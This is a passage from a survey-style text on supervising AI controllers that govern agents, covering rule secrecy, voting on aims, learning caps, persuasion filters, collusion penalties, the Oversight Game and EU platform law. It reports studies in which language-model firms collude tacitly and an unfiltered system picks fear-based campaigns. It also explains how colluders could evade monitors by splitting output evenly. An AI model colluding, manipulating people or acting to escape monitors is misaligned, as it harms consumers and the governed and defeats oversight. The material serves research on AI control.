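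Secrecy can prevent gaming, but it can also cause mistakes. Suppose a platform wants to give priority to drivers whose true reliability is at least 60, and any driver can inflate her score by up to 10 points. If the platform announces a cut-off of 70, every driver at 60 or above can reach it and nobody else can, so the platform makes no mistakes. If it keeps that cut-off secret, a driver at 62 who guesses 65 will raise her score only to 65 and lose the priority she deserves. But if secrecy stopped drivers from inflating their scores at all, the platform could use a cut-off of 60, make no mistakes and spare everyone the effort.

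Podimata describes work by Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who call the difference in errors between a secret rule and a published one the "price of opacity". It can be positive or negative. A published rule helps the operator when it makes people's reactions easier to predict. In the example, publishing the rule works only because all drivers can inflate their scores by the same amount. If some could add 10 points and others none, a cut-off of 70 would exclude honest drivers with scores between 60 and 70.

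Other results in the survey support publishing the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020) found that simple linear rules are enough to encourage genuine improvement when the rule-maker deals with one agent, but people can respond by improving only if they know, or can work out, what the rule rewards. Secrecy may also be unfair if people learn about a rule from those around them, because some groups will then know more than others. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) studied this problem. In the common-pool experiments, players preferred the readable rule, although its clearer instructions may explain part of that preference.

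Other results favour withholding some information. Cohen and colleagues (2024) show how an operator can release partial information that lets qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to game the rule. Braverman and Garg (2020) found that the most accurate rule may have to involve chance, which makes individual decisions harder to predict even when everyone knows the odds. Podimata notes that such rules may face legal problems.

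Secrecy also offers limited protection, since Uber and DoorDash drivers coordinated to game rules they could not read. But neither case includes a comparison of the same rule before and after publication, so neither shows how much publication would increase gaming.

Publishing a rule is riskier when agents can easily fake what it measures. Bidders who know exactly how a truthful auction works still have no reason to lie in it. M1 would be riskier to publish. Suppose five people share a pool and have 18 units each on average, and one of them contributes nothing. If she can hide 6 of her units, the average appears to fall below 17 and her share of the pool rises from about 1% to 8%. An operator could make hiding units less profitable by smoothing the jump in the table, or prevent it by checking what people own.

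## Supervision: who can set, limit and correct the controller

An operator can smooth the jump in M1 only if someone notices it and has the authority to change the table. People can supervise a controller by choosing its aim before training, and by restricting what it does and correcting its mistakes during use. Much of the work on supervision consists of proposals. The experiments mostly use simulated agents or language models, and several have no governed population.

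### Voting on the aim

Developers chose the aims of nearly all the controllers described so far. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the governed agents choose instead. In its framework, Social Environment Design, participants report their preferences over a list of possible aims, such as the highest total payoff or the highest payoff for the worst-off participant. A voting rule combines these preferences into one aim. The controller then sets the rules of the economy to pursue that aim, and the participants live under those rules until the next vote. In Democratic AI, by contrast, people voted on rules they had already played under. Voting on aims lets people decide before the controller sets the rules, but they have to trust it to pursue the aim in a way they would accept.

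Their example is a game in which players pick apples, and an area that they strip bare never regrows. The controller taxes the apples in three brackets and shares out the revenue equally. Its aim is to maximise

$$\eta \times (\text{total apples}) + (1-\eta)\times(\text{apples of the poorest player}),$$

where the vote sets $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues released code for the game but no results, so it remains a proposal.

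Voters may not get what they expect even if everyone is honest. Suppose one tax schedule gives four players a total of 100 apples and the poorest player 5, while another gives a total of 80 and the poorest 15. At $\eta = 0.5$, which looks like an even compromise between the total and the poorest player's share, the first schedule scores 52.5 and the second 47.5. The second wins only if $\eta$ is below one-third, because a total is a larger number than one player's share. Whoever chooses the units can therefore influence the result as much as the voters do.

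Voters may also exaggerate. In the apple game, $\eta$ is the average of the players' selfishness. If three players who wanted 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 reported those values, the average would be 0.5, but the first player could lower it to 0.43 by reporting 0. Using the median instead removes this incentive. The median is 0.4, and the first player can change it only by reporting more than 0.4, which moves it further from the 0.2 she wants.

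This works when the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. If people choose among three or more aims and may rank them in any order, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out every such remedy except dictatorship. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of truthful voting to future work. Their framework also allows the controller's owner to vote or to decide the outcome alone, as a seller would in an auction designed for revenue.

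### Protecting a minority

Koster and colleagues suggest that developers could protect minorities from a controller trained on majority votes by adding constraints to its training objective, though they take no position on whether to do so. In the earlier example from their investment game, the liberal egalitarian rule paid each player 8.8 coins when everyone contributed everything, less than the 10 the richest player started with. A guarantee that nobody who contributes everything ends up with less than they started with would raise the richest player's payment to 10 and lower the others' to 8.4. Three of the four voters would be worse off, so someone outside the vote might have to impose the guarantee.

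A controller that applies the same formula to everyone can still single out one person. The controller in Democratic AI could not use player labels, so it could not learn to pay nothing to "Player 2". But it could use the number of coins each player had, which identifies the rich player in a group with only one.

Koster and colleagues also want policymakers to be the "final arbiters" of whether a new rule is safe, fair and workable, but they did not test this step. The researchers also influenced the controller by choosing the rival rules it had to beat. An approver can examine a rule that fits on a chart, as the one in this study did, more easily than the weights of a network. Approval covers only the version that the approver examined. If the controller keeps learning, people must either approve every update or set limits in advance that no update can exceed.

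### Limits on learning

Setting limits in advance is the approach of de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*. Their controller assigns each task to one of several AI agents. An evaluator marks the agent's answer right or wrong, and the controller becomes more or less likely to choose that agent again. If $\theta_t$ are the controller's parameters, $\pi_{\theta_t}(A\mid x_t)$ its probability of choosing agent $A$ for task $x_t$, and $r_t$ the mark, either 1 or −1, the update is

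$$\theta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal C}\big(\theta_t + \alpha\, r_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(A\mid x_t)\big).$$

The part in brackets is ordinary reinforcement learning with step size $\alpha$. The operation $\Pi_{\mathcal C}$ then moves the parameters to the nearest point in a permitted set $\mathcal C$, which the controller cannot change. Whenever an update takes the parameters outside $\mathcal C$, the system raises an alert, slows the controller down or blocks it.

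As a simplified example, suppose no agent may receive more than 60% of the tasks, and learning would give three agents 80%, 15% and 5%. The nearest permitted split is 60%, 25% and 15%. The limit holds whatever the controller learns, but it can lower performance. If the first agent is right 95% of the time and the others 80%, the capped system is right at most 89% of the time.

In simulated financial tasks, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz found that learning without limits led one agent to dominate, especially when the controller learned quickly. With limits, the controller improved without this happening. They assumed an evaluator that is never wrong and that no agent tries to influence, so the test excludes the manipulation described in earlier sections. They also averaged each agent's share over all tasks, so one agent could handle every loan application and still stay below the cap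 on its share, unless another limit guaranteed the others a minimum chance at each task.

The hand-written rules in use near Nashville limit a learned controller's actions by correcting the speed limits it sets. They apply to each decision and don't change the learned policy.

### Filtering persuasion

Some controllers persuade agents instead of paying them. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tests a filter for such a controller on a simulated network of 80 agents, a few of which have many links. Every ten steps, a language model proposed a campaign to make the agents more cooperative, and the researchers added other candidate campaigns, many of them deliberately manipulative.

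The filter rejects campaigns that use fear, make exaggerated or misleading claims, or exceed a limit on intensity. It chooses among the rest by weighing the expected gain in cooperation against the risk of manipulation. It also reduces the dose of the chosen campaign by 30% and makes its effect fade faster. A plain filter, used for comparison, applies the same bans and then picks the most intense remaining campaign.

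| | Full filter | Plain filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Autonomy | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Integrity | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Fairness | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.888 |
| All four multiplied | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |

By the combined score, the full filter does 14.9% better than no filter. But the agents are formulas, and so is their autonomy:

$$\text{autonomy} = 1 - 0.18 \times \text{average}(\text{exposure}\times\text{susceptibility}).$$

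Exposure is the accumulated effect of the campaigns on an agent. The filter cuts exposure directly, so the autonomy score was bound to rise. The formula also treats an honest moral appeal and a frightening lie as equally harmful if they produce the same exposure.

In the experiment, the unfiltered system picked a fear-based campaign all ten times, although the language model had consistently proposed moral appeals based on facts. The researchers had supplied the manipulative candidates, and the selection step chose them because they had the highest predicted cooperation. Developers may therefore need to supervise the step that picks among a model's proposals as well as the model.

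The bans on fear and false claims made no separate difference in the main run, because all 23 campaigns the filter rejected exceeded the intensity limit. In five repeated runs, the combined score averaged 0.650 without a filter, 0.726 with the plain filter and 0.737 with the full filter. The plain filter therefore achieved most of the improvement, and the difference between the two filters could be due to chance.

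No condition tested the agents without a campaign. The simulated agents cooperated about 65% of the time at the start. If that rate had held without a campaign and the other three scores had been perfect, the combined score would have been about 0.65, roughly the same as with unfiltered persuasion.

### Public rules with penalties

A ban in a model's instructions may not be enough when the model gains by breaking it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes changing what AI agents gain or lose by their actions. Its main tool is a "governance graph", which defines who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how to record and review the evidence. The graph is meant to make compliance the best choice in every context, but the paper does not prove that it does.

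In *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on pairs of language models that ran competing firms. The firms chose how much of several goods to produce, and the market then set the prices, a setup economists call Cournot competition. Earlier research had found that language models in such markets tend to divide the goods between them, even though they cannot talk to each other and nobody tells them to collude.

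A small example shows why they would. Suppose there are two goods, production is free, and the price of each good is 10 minus its total output. If the firms compete, each makes 3.3 units of each good, the price is 3.3, and each firm earns 22.2. If each firm makes 5 units of one good and leaves the other to its rival, the price is 5 and each earns 25. An instruction not to collude does not change these figures, but a penalty that averages more than 2.8 a round makes competing more profitable. If monitors detect the collusion only half the time, the penalty for each detection has to exceed 5.6.

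In the experiment, one program looked for evidence of collusion in public market data. Another imposed only penalties listed in the published graph and recorded each step in a log that nobody could alter. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of models.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance and in 5.6% with the graph. The average level of collusion, on the study's scale, fell from 3.1 to 1.8. A written ban in the models' instructions produced no reliable improvement. The graph's measured effect is large, but the graph gave the models both penalties and information about the rules, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

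The main measures were how far firms specialised and how concentrated the markets were. These may miss another kind of collusion. In the example above, each firm could make 2.5 units of each good. The price would again be 5 and each firm would earn 25, but neither would specialise and their market shares would be equal, as under competition. An agent that learned what the monitors looked for would have a reason to collude this way.

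The governed agents in this experiment were language models, while the enforcer followed a published document. Operators could restrict a learned controller in a similar way by listing the only measures it may take against the agents it governs, though the experiment did not test this.

### An agent that decides when to ask

Limits written in advance cannot cover every case, so a controller may also need to ask a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the decision to ask. A fixed policy proposes an action at each step. The AI decides whether to act on it or ask, and at the same time the human decides whether to trust or check. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human checks.

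Their main theorem assumes that the interaction is a Markov potential game. This means that a single function $\Phi$, the potential, tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player $i$ changes its policy and the other does not, the change in that player's long-run value $V^i$ is equal to the change in the potential:

$$\Delta V^i = \Delta\Phi.$$

When the AI switches from asking to acting in some situation, the human's value changes by

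$$\Delta V^{\mathrm H} = \Delta\Phi + \Delta U^{\mathrm H},$$

where $U^{\mathrm H}$ is a part of the human's value that depends only on the AI's policy. If the AI does not lose by the switch, the first term is not negative. Overman and Bayati assume that the second is not negative either, which they call the ask-burden assumption. It rules out cases where the human benefits, apart from any change in the potential, from being asked more often. It follows that if the switch benefits the AI, it cannot harm the human.

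The potential condition alone does not give this protection. The earlier prisoner's dilemma meets the condition exactly. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1, so the number of defectors serves as the potential. But each defection also lowers the other player's payoff by 3. In the notation above, $\Delta\Phi$ is 1 and the other player's $\Delta U$ is −4.

A population with interests of its own can therefore satisfy the potential condition and still suffer when the controller acts alone. To protect everyone, the second assumption would have to hold for each governed agent. It fails for a controller that divides a fixed budget and benefits from moving 10 units from one worker to another, because the first worker loses. The theorem also protects only the human who oversees the system, so it doesn't protect a platform's drivers if that person manages the platform and it profits from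 low pay. Overman and Bayati model only two players and leave larger groups to future work.

Developers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the AI and the human the same reward. The theorem then adds little, because anything that benefits one benefits the other by definition. A weaker result allows each side's reward to differ from a shared one by up to $\kappa$ per step. If the AI gains by acting alone, the human's loss is then at most

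$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the human could lose up to 4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most anyone can get in total is 100.

Even with identical rewards, both sides may settle on the wrong behaviour. Overman and Bayati tested the model on a grid with patches of lava, where an unsafe step reduces the shared reward by 50, and asking and checking each reduce it by 0.1. When the proposed step leads into lava, the shared reward is as follows.

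| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the AI to ask and the human to check. But the AI acting and the human trusting it is also an equilibrium, because neither can avoid the lava by changing alone. As in the stag hunt, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Here, if the AI asks more than 0.2% of the time, the human should check, so the bad equilibrium is easy to escape. If checking lowered the payoff by 10 instead of 0.1, the AI would have to ask more than 20% of the time before the human should check.

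In the experiment, both sides intervened about half the time at first and in about 28% of steps by the end. Unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero. The human's correction was only a random choice among safe moves, so the human did not need to know how to do the task.

Overman and Bayati then trained two copies of a language model on 114 scenarios involving tools such as smart locks and payment services, and tested them on 30 others. The copy playing the AI asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, while the copy playing the human checked in 99.8% and 2.7%. These figures measure how well two models with the same reward can coordinate. A person who has to answer such requests all day may be much less reliable. Neither experiment included a governed population.

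### Supervision that causes failures

In the Oversight Game, nobody can stop an AI that does not ask. A stronger supervisor can block actions without waiting for a request, but its interventions may cause new failures. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026) studies this with a hand-written program, called a governor, that supervises one AI agent looking for a file. The governor becomes stricter after a failure and blocks attempts to repeat the failed action.

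Ziegler deliberately made the governor's interventions harmful. Whenever the governor became stricter, the agent's next tool call could fail. When the governor first moved from normal to alert, the probability of failure was 56% at a cost setting of 1 and 100% at a setting of 2. The governor then treated the failed action as a mistake and blocked the agent from retrying it, although a retry might have worked. One artificial failure could therefore use up the agent's remaining steps.

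Ziegler also tested a governor that intervenes less often after it has caused failures. It keeps a running average $r$ of these failures, in which the latest tool use counts for 30%, and intervenes with probability $1 - kr$, or never if $kr$ exceeds 1. With $k = 3$, one failure after a clean record lowers the probability of intervening from 100% to 10%. One successful tool use then raises it to 37%.

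The table shows how often two hand-coded agents completed the task. The cost setting is 2 wherever interventions cause failures. The persistent agent tends to repeat failed actions, while the impulsive agent chooses more randomly.

| | Persistent agent | Impulsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 31% | 9% |
| Governor whose interventions cause no failures | 88% | 51% |
| Governor whose interventions cause failures | 19% | 11% |
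| Same governor, backing off | 40% | 10% |
| Same governor, intervening at random about as often | 30% | 8% |

The persistent agent did worse with the harmful governor than with none. Backing off helped more than simply intervening less often, because the governor backed off just when it had caused a problem. The impulsive agent did badly without a governor, so it gained nothing when the governor backed off.

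The pattern was similar when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older language model from Google. It completed 83% of episodes when interventions caused no failures. At a cost setting of 2, it completed 33%, or 75% if the governor backed off with $k = 3$. On one of the six tasks, however, backing off reduced successes from eight out of eight to five.

Ziegler imposed the failures and told the governor which ones it had caused. The results show how a supervisor can make a small disturbance last, but not how often real supervisors create one. An operator would have to work out which failures followed from its own interventions, which is harder when thousands of agents are reacting to the controller and to one another. The table also suggests a simple way to test any supervisor by comparing it with no supervisor.

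### Legal duties

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to supervise the automated systems that manage gig workers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. Platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. They must employ enough people to oversee these systems, give them the training and authority to override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions.

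These duties mainly concern correcting a controller in use. Workers' representatives take part in the evaluations, but the directive gives workers no vote on what the controller should maximise. Two years is also a long time between evaluations of a system that learns continuously. A dispatcher that matches drivers and riders every five seconds would run more than twelve million rounds in that time.

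The requirement for a human decision applies most clearly when a platform closes an account. Its application is less clear when a controller gradually sends a driver fewer or worse requests, because no single decision may be serious enough to trigger it. A reviewer who checked each decision separately could find nothing wrong, even as the driver's income fell over several months.
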